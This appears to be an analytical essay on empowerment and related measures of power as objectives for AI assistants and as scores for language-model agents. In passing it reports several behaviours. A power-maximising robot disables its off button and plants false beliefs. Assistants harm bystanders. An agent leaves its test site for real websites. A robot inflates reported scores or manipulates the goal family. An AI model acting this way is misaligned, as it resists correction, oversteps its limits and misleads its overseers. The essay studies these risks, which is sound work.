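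### Commands that deliver the wrong goal

Suppose a machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the chosen drink 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. If a customer is equally likely to want either, an observer learns which one she wanted when a drink arrives and learns nothing about it when none does, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose someone now swaps the machine's wiring. The customer still presses "tea" when she wants tea, but gets coffee 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much about her goal as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. The machine's empowerment score for her also stays at 0.9 bits. But her success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general version for any way of exchanging the goals that commands deliver, so no amount of goal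 revelation can by itself guarantee any success.

A customer who notices the swap can correct for it, as with the swapped labels on the lamp panel. If she uses a two-drink machine every day, the failure would be brief. It is more serious when there are many commands or only one chance. A keyboard with 26 letters has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible arrangements, all with the same capacity, so an assistant rewarded for capacity has no reason to choose a sensible one.

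As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, Reddy, Levine and Dragan noted in 2022 that shuffling an interface's keys doesn't change how much information passes from commands to results. They added a reward for commands that depend clearly on the user's situation, since people may give more erratic commands when an interface is confusing. This should help if people do behave this way, but checking whether they get what they were trying to get doesn't depend on that assumption.

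### How often the measures agree

To test cases that weren't specially designed, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and she always chose the action most likely to reach her goal. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

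They then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure and compared the rankings with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that both rankings put about seven out of eight pairs of states in the same order.

| Measures | Average τ | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
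| Empowerment and floor | 0.581 | not reported |

In these simulations, the floor always rises with individual power, so 0.581 is also the rank correlation between empowerment and individual power. The two measures rank about one pair of states in five in opposite orders.

The agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. When the measures disagree, the difference is usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. However, agreement was lower with more actions and outcomes. The τ between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.863 with 4 actions and 3 outcomes to 0.700 with 12 actions and 8 outcomes.

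The simulation's design also makes agreement more likely. It has no useless switches, because every outcome could be someone's goal, and no swapped commands, because the person knows what each action does.

### Assistants that increase a person's empowerment

Several researchers have proposed robots that act to increase a person's empowerment instead of the robot's own. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) hoped to use empowerment to produce behaviour like that required by Asimov's laws, such as protecting a human partner, without the robot having to understand human language or conventions. They demonstrated the idea in simple scenarios.

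*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a bonus for human empowerment to an assistant's usual reward and tested the assistant with real users. This assistant did not beat one that already knew the person's goal, but it was meant to help when the goal is hard to infer. *AvE* also replaced channel capacity with a score that takes less computation. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, this score measures how varied the reachable end states are. Variety isn't the same as control, as the flickering lamp shows, so the results support the general idea more than the formula.

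Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in larger worlds by learning compact descriptions of states and what tends to follow them. Their assistant outperformed earlier methods on artificial test problems and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also give a theoretical reason to expect empowerment to help. As *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* explains, if rewards are spread uniformly over the states, the mutual information between actions and later states gives a lower bound on average reward. The switches example doesn't contradict this result, because the person there gets nothing for any arrangement of the switches, so the assumption of uniform rewards doesn't hold.

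People can't always make use of more options, even when every option is worth having. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any one of the others. With an exponent of 2, her individual power changes as follows.

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
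| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits | 6.64 bits |

Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best menu has 19 items, while an assistant that maximises empowerment would keep adding more. But with an exponent of 1, the formula would also favour endless menus, because the total of the capabilities would keep rising towards 20. The preference for a manageable menu therefore comes from the weight on reliability as well as from taking mistakes into account.

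Individual power also has problems as an objective. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot that tries to increase it would usually disable a button that destroys the robot, since people would permanently lose the robot's help if someone pressed the button. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them reach more goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore don't call any of the measures a safe objective.

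### Helping one person at another's expense

Increasing the empowerment of the person being assisted may harm somebody else, even if it helps that person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small grids where a user and a bystander each walk to a series of goals and an assistant moves boxes. Some assistants learned to raise the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead. Others tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. Each kind of assistant was tested on 100 randomly generated layouts, and the table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

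| What the assistant can do | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking the way out, because the user had no reason to go there. Goal inference led to constant freezing, perhaps because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistants trained for empowerment had less reason to do this, because they predicted the user's future by assuming the bystander would move at random.

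The percentages are hard to interpret because the definition counts any loss of empowerment. If Yang and colleagues set no minimum, estimation errors alone could produce a rate of about 50% even when the assistant had no effect on the bystander. They also measured on-policy empowerment, which depends on actual behaviour, so a bystander's score could fall because she moved differently, even if she had just as many options. The individual layouts are more convincing because we can see how the assistant gets in the way.

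One possible solution is an assistant that tries to increase both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where the empowerment-trained assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Somebody also has to decide how much each person's empowerment counts.

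### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* tests whether empowerment can help evaluate AI agents without a list of tasks. It measures on-policy empowerment using the mutual information between an agent's action and the state a random number of steps later. The score reflects how well the agent uses its situation, so a capable agent and a weak one can score differently in the same world.

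In simple text games, the scores rose and fell with the agents' average reward. When the researchers stopped telling an agent to reason step by step before acting, its score in a grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and its reward fell too. They also tested four models from 2024 and 2025 in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between score and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents found the right pages but reasoned badly about prices. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was correlated even less with reward, at −0.04 to 0.16.

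The exceptions resemble the useless switches. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model did badly but got quite a high score. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test site for real websites, where it could reach many pages unrelated to its task. In a customer-service test called τ-bench, ranking three sizes of one model by score gave the same order as ranking them by reward for airline requests, but the opposite order for retail requests. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message, so their actions had distinct, predictable effects that didn't help customers. All three models failed at least 93% of these tasks, so there was also little difference in ability for the score to detect.

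The measure may be more useful for spotting when an agent gains access to something. In one version of the shopping site's administration pages, the agent had to find a username and password before it could log in. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, although the program was given no information that logging in mattered. The true value can't be negative, so the estimates are sometimes off by about a tenth of a bit, but the gap was statistically significant. An agent that suddenly gains access is worth checking whether or not it is doing its task.

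### Measuring and maximising

Empowerment can correlate with success strongly enough to be a useful measure and still be a poor score to maximise. Suppose an assistant can choose among 100 interfaces and scores each by its normalised empowerment, from 0 to 1. For 99 of them, the score equals the user's chance of reaching her goal, and these scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.98. The last is a board of useless switches, with a score of 1 and no chance of success. Over all 100, the rank correlation between score and chance of success is 0.94, as high as the best result in WebArena. For an interface picked at random, the score will nearly always match the user's chance of success. But an assistant that picks the interface with the highest score will always choose the switches.

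Csaky proves a bound on this kind of loss. If the difference between two scores on the same scale varies by at most Ω across the options, then choosing the best option by one score loses at most Ω on the other. Here the difference is 0 for the ordinary interfaces and 1 for the switches, so Ω is 1 and the bound allows a total loss. A correlation averages over the tested options, so it can miss the worst option that the assistant could find, which Ω depends on. The more an assistant can change about its surroundings, the less we can learn about Ω from tests in small grids and on ordinary websites.

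If we know what people were trying to do, we can check whether they succeeded. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using records of real interactions to compare how often people reach their goal with how often they would reach it by chance. If there are four possible goals and a typical interaction satisfies one of them, the chance rate is 25%. A success rate of 90% then guarantees at least 1.37 bits of goal revelation. But a success rate of zero also guarantees 0.42 bits, because an observer can rule out whichever goal the person reached. The success rate is therefore more informative than the number of bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on either measure, because that would create an incentive to distort the records.

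## Whether empowerment hides a choice of goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the formula for empowerment has no variable for a goal, and renaming the outcomes doesn't change the result. If one action leads to a hospital and another to a car park, the agent has one bit of empowerment, and it would still have one bit if the two places swapped names, because neither counts for more on account of what it is. This supports the view that empowerment avoids choosing among goals.

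A measure can treat outcomes equally and still have a goal prior. Like empowerment, POWER doesn't change when outcomes are renamed, provided its rewards are independent and identically distributed, yet it explicitly averages over goals. Treating outcomes equally also requires deciding what counts as one outcome.

### Splitting an outcome

Suppose a traveller can choose between the mountains and the coast and always reaches the one she chooses. Her empowerment is one bit. The hotel on the coast has eight rooms, and guests pick their own. If the output records the room as well as the region, she has nine outcomes to choose from, and her empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The probing distribution now gives the coast a weight of 8/9 instead of 1/2.

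POWER involves the same decision, this time about rewards. Her POWER is that of nine end states if each room has its own independent reward, and of two if all the rooms share one reward.

| What counts | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Region only | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Region and room, with a separate reward for each room | 3.17 bits | 0.900 |
| Region and room, with one reward for all the rooms | 3.17 bits | 0.667 |

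To ignore the rooms, we need a coarser sensor for empowerment and a different goal prior for POWER. Ignoring them can also change how options rank. A resort with four regions and no choice of rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits and a POWER of 0.8. By either measure, it ranks above the traveller's options if we ignore rooms and below them if we count rooms.

The best reply is that empowerment ignores any difference the agent can't control, without anyone having to decide that it doesn't matter. Suppose the hotel assigns rooms at random. The traveller's empowerment stays at 1 bit even if the output records her room, because the room number adds no information about her choice. POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.630 if each room has its own reward, because the expected reward from a random room is the average of eight draws, which is rarely very high. Anyone using POWER therefore has to consider how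 rewards vary among the rooms even when guests can't choose them.

This reply covers only differences the agent cannot control. When the traveller can choose her room, the table of probabilities does not distinguish choosing a room from choosing a region. The board of useless switches scored so well for the same reason.

A goal prior can let the rooms matter a little by making their rewards similar but not identical. We could imitate this with a sensor that reads the room number only half the time, which gives an empowerment of 1.94 bits. But if the real sensor reads the number every time, the only reason to add this noise is that we think rooms matter less than regions.

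### A prior that nobody chose

Even with the outcomes settled, the probing distribution looks a little like a goal prior, since it gives each action a weight. To see what kind of prior it might be, imagine a forecaster who must assign probabilities q to the outcomes before she knows what the agent will do. Her loss is log₂(1/q(s′)) for the outcome s′ that occurs, so it is larger the less she expected that outcome. A rival who knew the action a could use the true probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and would have a smaller loss on average. The difference between their average losses is the relative entropy D(p(· | s, a)‖q). In data compression, this is the average number of extra bits a code uses when it was designed for the wrong probabilities, which engineers call *redundancy*.

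The forecaster wants one forecast that won't cost her too much whatever the agent does. The *redundancy–capacity theorem* gives the smallest worst-case cost she can achieve:

C = min over q of maxₐ D(p(· | s, a)‖q)

The two facts behind the Blahut–Arimoto stopping rule are enough to prove it. Let q\* be the average outcome distribution under the probing distribution.

1. For any forecast q, averaging the costs with the probing weights gives C + D(q\*‖q). At least one action therefore costs the forecaster C or more.
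2. If she forecasts q\*, no action costs her more than C.

So q\* achieves a worst-case cost of C. Any other forecast does worse, because D(q\*‖q) is then greater than zero.

Now suppose an opponent draws the agent's action at random and tells the forecaster the odds but not the draw. Her best forecast is the average outcome distribution for those odds, and her average penalty is the mutual information between action and outcome. The opponent maximises this penalty by using the probing distribution as the odds. Statisticians call this distribution a *least favourable prior*. The calculation therefore includes a prior, but the channel determines it, so nobody has to choose it.

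The action weights used to compute empowerment would be a strange prior over a person's wishes. At a lamp panel that always works, the weights are 50% for ON and 50% for OFF. If ON starts to fail half the time, leaving the lamp dark, the best weights become 40% for ON and 60% for OFF, and the person has 0.322 bits of empowerment. If the weights described what she wants, the faulty switch would have made her want light less.

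Empowerment's weights also depend on the state, so they differ between the two panels we are comparing. POWER uses a single distribution over rewards for every state, so a difference in POWER can only come from what the agent can do in each state. A defender of empowerment can answer that the rule for finding the weights is the same everywhere. We can compare two cars by their top speeds even if each reaches its top speed in a different gear, and the choice of gear doesn't express a preference. I think this answer works, as long as we read empowerment as the upper limit of an agent's influence and not as an average over goals.

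### Why no fixed prior gives the same ranking

A small example shows that no fixed goal prior can rank states in the same order as empowerment if rewards depend on where the agent ends up. The changing weights alone don't prove this.

In one town, a shuttle takes a visitor to the lake or the hills, whichever she chooses. In another, she can choose the coast or the forest. Both towns then get faulty shuttles that go to the lake on half of all trips, whatever she chooses.

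| Shuttle | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Lake or hills, reliable | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Coast or forest, reliable | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Lake or hills, faulty | 0.322 bits | 0.583 |
| Coast or forest, faulty | 0.5 bits | 0.583 |

In the second town, a trip to the lake is obviously a fault, so an onlooker knows when to disregard the result. In the first town, the visitor may have chosen the lake. That ambiguity reduces the information the onlooker gets, but it doesn't affect how much the visitor enjoys the place where she ends up.

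The POWER figures assume independent rewards between 0 and 1, but the argument holds for any reward distribution. The fault sends half of her trips to the lake without changing her best choice, so her new POWER is half her old POWER plus half the average reward at the lake. Any distribution that ranks the reliable shuttles equally must therefore rank the faulty ones equally too, but empowerment ranks only the reliable ones equally.

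The argument also works without an exact tie. If the coast-or-forest shuttle also mixed up its two destinations on 1% of the trips that should reach them, its empowerment would be 0.919 bits without the lake fault and 0.46 bits with it. Empowerment would then rank this town second without the fault and first with it. No fixed distribution over rewards for the destinations can reverse the order in this way.

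### Preparing for an unknown reward

Research on skill discovery connects information and goals more directly. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask whether skills learned without a reward prepare an agent for whatever reward it gets later.

ρ(s) describes a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier time counting for more. A skill-discovery program weights policies so that the states visited reveal as much as possible about which policy the agent is following. This maximum is again a channel capacity, with whole policies as the inputs.

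The agent then faces an adversary. It starts with some distribution ρ over states, the adversary assigns a reward r(s) to every state, and the agent changes to a new distribution ρ\*. Its total cost, in nats, is

regret + D(ρ\*‖ρ)

where *regret* is the average reward of the best possible policy minus the average reward of ρ\*. The relative entropy stands for the effort of changing.

Let ρ⁺ be the distribution of the best policy for the adversary's reward. The agent can keep its penalty to at most D(ρ⁺‖ρ) by switching entirely to ρ⁺, which leaves no regret. The adversary can force a penalty that large for any ρ⁺ by setting r(s) = ln[ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)]. The worst-case penalty is therefore the largest D(ρ⁺‖ρ) over all policies. By the redundancy–capacity theorem, the best starting distribution is the average of the skills' distributions, and its worst-case penalty is the capacity.

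Suppose an agent can divide its time between two rooms however it likes. If it starts with half its time in each, the worst reward an adversary can choose gives it a penalty of 0.69 nats (one bit). If it starts with 90% in one room, the adversary can put all the reward in the other, and the penalty rises towards 2.30 nats.

This seems to be good news for anyone who wants to avoid a goal prior, because the agent prepares for every reward without knowing how likely any of them is. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

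- Rewards depend only on the state, and the adversary can make them as large as it likes. If the rewards of the two rooms could differ by at most 1, the worst cost from an even start would be 0.38 nats.
- The agent prepares for the worst case. Someone who knows that most tasks are in one room would rather start there.
- The agent can move directly from one distribution over states to another. Eysenbach and colleagues call this idealised and somewhat unrealistic, since a real agent has to explore and adjust the parameters of its policy.
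- Each skill has its own separate parameters, whereas practical programs share one network among all the skills.

A goal prior also appears when the adversary can randomise. Suppose it draws a skill using the learned weights, then rewards each state by the logarithm of the ratio between the time that skill spends there and the weighted average across skills. The average distribution of the skills is also the best start against this prior. But the rewards are derived from the channel and can be extreme. In the two-room example, each reward function gives one of the rooms a reward of minus infinity.

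The theorem also gives no reason to prefer states with high empowerment, because capacity here is the agent's worst-case cost. An agent locked in one room never has to adapt and has no regret, so its worst-case cost is zero. The result supports a particular starting point for an agent with a given set of options, but it doesn't compare different sets of options.

### Goals that get no weight

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that every skill with a positive weight is optimal for some reward, but not every policy that is optimal for some reward is learned as a skill. Barring an unlikely coincidence, the program learns no more distinct skills than there are states, while the number of policies that are optimal for some reward can grow exponentially. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are at most 10 distinct skills but up to 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) such policies. Adding the agent's actions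 to the output, or rewarding one combination of state and action at a time, doesn't solve this in general.

A robot guard with three patrol routines shows what can go missing.

| Routine | Kitchen | Hall | Garden | Relative entropy from the average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.447 bits | 1/2 |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.447 bits | 1/2 |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.064 bits | 0 |

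An owner who mainly worries about the garden should choose routine 3, which spends twice as long there as the others. But routine 3 has zero weight, so deleting it leaves the capacity at 0.447 bits. Deleting it would lower POWER with independent rewards, because POWER averages over owners and routine 3 is the best choice for some of them. If we read the weights as a goal prior, that prior gives zero probability to the owner who mainly worries about the garden.

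One can again reply that the weights shouldn't be read that way, and they are the right weights for making the routines recognisable. But routine 3 is a real option, and losing it would matter to somebody. Empowerment can be neutral about the names of the outcomes and still fail to count an option that is needed only for some goals.

### Goal-reaching as a form of empowerment

In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, a program draws a goal from a chosen distribution and rewards the agent for getting close to it. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that this common method is a special case of *variational empowerment*, the paper's term for maximising the variational lower bound.

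If G is the goal and S the state the agent reaches, the bound is

I(G; S) ≥ H(G) + E[log₂ q(G | S)]

where q is an observer's guess about the goal. Suppose this guess isn't learned but is a fixed bell curve centred on wherever the agent is, as though the observer always thought "the goal is probably near here". The logarithm of a bell curve falls in proportion to the squared distance from its centre, and H(G) is constant because the researcher has fixed the distribution of goals. Maximising the bound is then the same as minimising the average squared distance between the agent and its goal. Choi and colleagues note that this bound on the information is generally very loose.

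Empowerment turns into goal-reaching only if a researcher fixes both the guess and the goal distribution. The capacity calculation fixes neither, so the link to goal-reaching doesn't show that empowerment contained a goal distribution all along.

Letting the program adjust more of this is more revealing. Choi and colleagues simulated a point that moves in two directions, with random gusts in one of them. The program learned how wide the bell curve should be in each direction, and settled on widths of 0.368 for the calm direction and 1.648 for the windy one. Although no one had specified that the calm direction mattered more, missing the goal by a given distance in that direction lowers the reward they derive from these widths by about 4.5 times as much as missing it by the same distance in the windy one.

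They see this as an advantage, because the agent stops wasting effort on what it can't control. In a ten-dimensional version, it learned to reach goals in a calm dimension faster than an agent with fixed widths. But if someone's goal lies in the windy direction, the program has made that goal less important because it is hard to reach. This resembles the weights at the panel with the bad ON switch.

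A higher information score doesn't always mean better performance on goals that people choose. In one test, a simulated humanoid learned 1,000 skills. Relabeling past attempts during training with the goals they appeared to have reached raised the average information score from −8.9 to 3.4, but the squared error in matching a set of target velocities also rose, from 0.33 to 1.57. With a simulated cheetah and the same number of skills, both the score and the error improved. The researchers had to choose the target movements to make these comparisons.

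### Signalling as the hidden task

Another way to look for a hidden goal is to ask what task would have empowerment as its score. Suppose an agent receives a message and acts, and an observer who sees only the outcome assigns a probability to each possible message. Their shared score is log₂ of the probability assigned to the true message, minus log₂ of its probability beforehand. With two equally likely messages, they score 1 bit if the observer is certain and correct, and 0 if the observer has learned nothing. The highest average score, over all ways of choosing messages and turning them into actions, is the channel capacity.

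So empowerment does correspond to a family of goals. Each goal is to make the observer believe a particular message, and a logarithmic rule scores the result. This also explains the two faulty shuttles. Someone who uses her destination as a signal cares whether she could have ended up at the lake by accident, whereas someone who just wants to go to the lake doesn't.

One reply is that almost any maximum can be described as a task. A car's top speed is its score in a race, but measuring the speed doesn't commit anyone to racing. The goals in the signalling task are also unusual, because the value of an outcome depends on what else the agent might have done. At the lamp panel, an observer learns nothing from the light if the person always presses ON, so no fixed reward for light can reproduce the light's value in the task.

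I find this convincing when someone only wants to measure influence. I find it less convincing when empowerment is used as a reward, because the agent then seeks places from which it could send many signals, whether or not anyone wants to receive them. The robot that fills its notebook with random letters goes beyond seeking such places, because it actually sends the signals.

The logarithmic score is also a choice, and another reasonable score can change the ranking. In the earlier comparison, one agent has two certain outcomes and the other has three outcomes that it reaches with 85% reliability. Instead of using logarithms, the observer could guess one message, and we could count how often the guess is right compared with chance.

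| | Two certain outcomes | Three outcomes, 85% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score (empowerment) | 1 bit | 0.825 bits |
| Chance of a right guess | 100% | 85% |
| Chance without seeing the outcome | 50% | 33% |
| Improvement over chance | 2 times | 2.55 times |

The logarithmic score ranks the two certain outcomes higher, while counting right guesses ranks the three unreliable ones higher. The logarithm of the improvement in right guesses is 1 bit for the two certain outcomes and 1.35 bits for the three unreliable ones. These numbers also equal the individual power, with an exponent of 1, of a rational person whose goals are the separate outcomes. The measures therefore differ partly in how they value unreliable success.

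A defender can justify capacity by what it means when an agent uses a channel many times, but this justification is much weaker for a one-time choice.

### Values, distinctions and priors

People who say that empowerment needs no goals may be making any of three claims, and the arguments above affect them differently.

The claim that empowerment assigns no values to outcomes is correct, because no outcome scores higher for being pleasant, useful or morally important. But someone who uses empowerment as a reward does assign values to the states from which the agent acts, according to the channel from actions to outcomes in each state.

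Measuring empowerment still requires someone to choose which outcomes count as distinct. Counting each hotel room as a separate outcome can raise the traveller's score from 1 bit to 3.17 bits, even though the hotel hasn't changed. We can skip this choice only for differences that the agent can't influence.

Critics claim that empowerment is equivalent to some goal prior, and whether they are right depends on what counts as a prior. If a prior must be one fixed distribution over rewards for end states, the claim is false, as the shuttles show. The claim is true if the prior may change with each channel and its goals may include signalling a message or beating a forecaster. But even then, it doesn't show that the designer has hidden a preference in the measure, because the prior is worked out from the channel afterwards. Leike and Hutter's result on intelligence scores is a useful warning that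 finding *some* prior that fits means little.

### Are sensors easier to choose than goals?

If the real choice is which outcomes to count, empowerment is still an improvement wherever that choice is easier to defend than a choice of goals. It often is when the agent has its own senses. A biologist can find out whether a bacterium has a receptor for a certain sugar, and engineers who disagree about what a robot should do can still agree on what its camera can resolve. The agent's own senses are also the natural choice when empowerment guides its behaviour.

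In simulations, researchers often design the sensor rather than take it as given. Wilson and colleagues' reduced list of observations gives more sensible results than the full list, but judging those results sensible requires some idea of what matters in the maze.

The problem is worse when we want to measure how much power people have. The traveller can easily tell room 5 from room 6, so her actual senses give 3.17 bits. To get 1 bit, we have to say the difference doesn't matter to her, which is a claim about her goals. Describing this claim as a choice of sensor makes it look like a technical setting, so critics may not notice there is anything to dispute.

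Sensors are easier to justify than goals when we can discover the sensors by examining the agent and the question is what that agent could do on purpose, but I don't think this holds in general. When we have to leave out things a person can perceive because we think she doesn't care about them, a list of goals would state that judgement more openly.

### An explicit list of goals

Heitzig and Potham take this more open route by using a broad family of goals. They describe the requirement that every state belong to some goal as a very weak form of goal-agnosticism. Another of their axioms, *neutrality*, allows an individual's power to depend on how many goals she can reach and how reliably, but not on which goals they are.

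Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that individual power carries no prior, because the robot has no belief about which goal a person holds. But they also show that we can write it as

I(s) = log₂ N + log₂(average of C_g(s)^ζ over the N goals)

The average gives every goal the same weight. If N is fixed, ranking states by individual power is therefore the same as ranking them by this average. The robot's scores are the same as if it believed that all the goals were equally likely, though it doesn't have to believe this.

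Writing the goals down doesn't solve the problem of splitting. If the traveller can reach every goal with certainty and without delay, her individual power depends only on how many goals are on the list.

| Goals on the list | Number of goals | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains, coast | 2 | 1 bit |
| Mountains, each of the eight rooms | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Mountains, coast, each of the eight rooms | 10 | 3.32 bits |

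Heitzig and Potham concede in an appendix that a goal family can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. They consider making every possible state a goal, which would simplify the calculation and remove the need for a separate list of goals. But if the states include room numbers, the measure again gives the traveller 3.17 bits, and whoever defines the states has chosen the goals.

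A more promising idea for this problem, from their conclusion, is to replace the plain sum over goals with an average under a prior that changes as the robot learns what people want. Suppose half of all travellers want the mountains and the other half each want a particular room, with the eight rooms equally popular. If only one room is open, 9/16 of the travellers can get what they want. Opening the other seven raises this to 100%, a gain of 0.83 bits, compared with 2.17 bits under the plain sum. If the travellers to the coast don't care which room they get, opening more rooms adds nothing. The prior can therefore weight the choice of rooms by how much travellers care about it.

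But this gives up some of what made individual power attractive. Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid inferring a person's current goals, because goals change and behaviour doesn't fully reveal them. They suggest that a broad family of goals could instead come from what large language models have learned about human goals, which would require statistics about people but no data on any particular person. They expect this to reduce the harm from getting one person's goals wrong.

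A robot that helps to define the goal family could also choose one that makes its own work look good. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and call for independent testing, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of family. A robot could inflate empowerment in the same way if it can influence what counts as an outcome. For example, it could start recording room numbers and report an extra 2.17 bits for every guest. With an explicit list of goals, an auditor could at least see that eight rooms had been added and ask the guests whether they cared which room they got.
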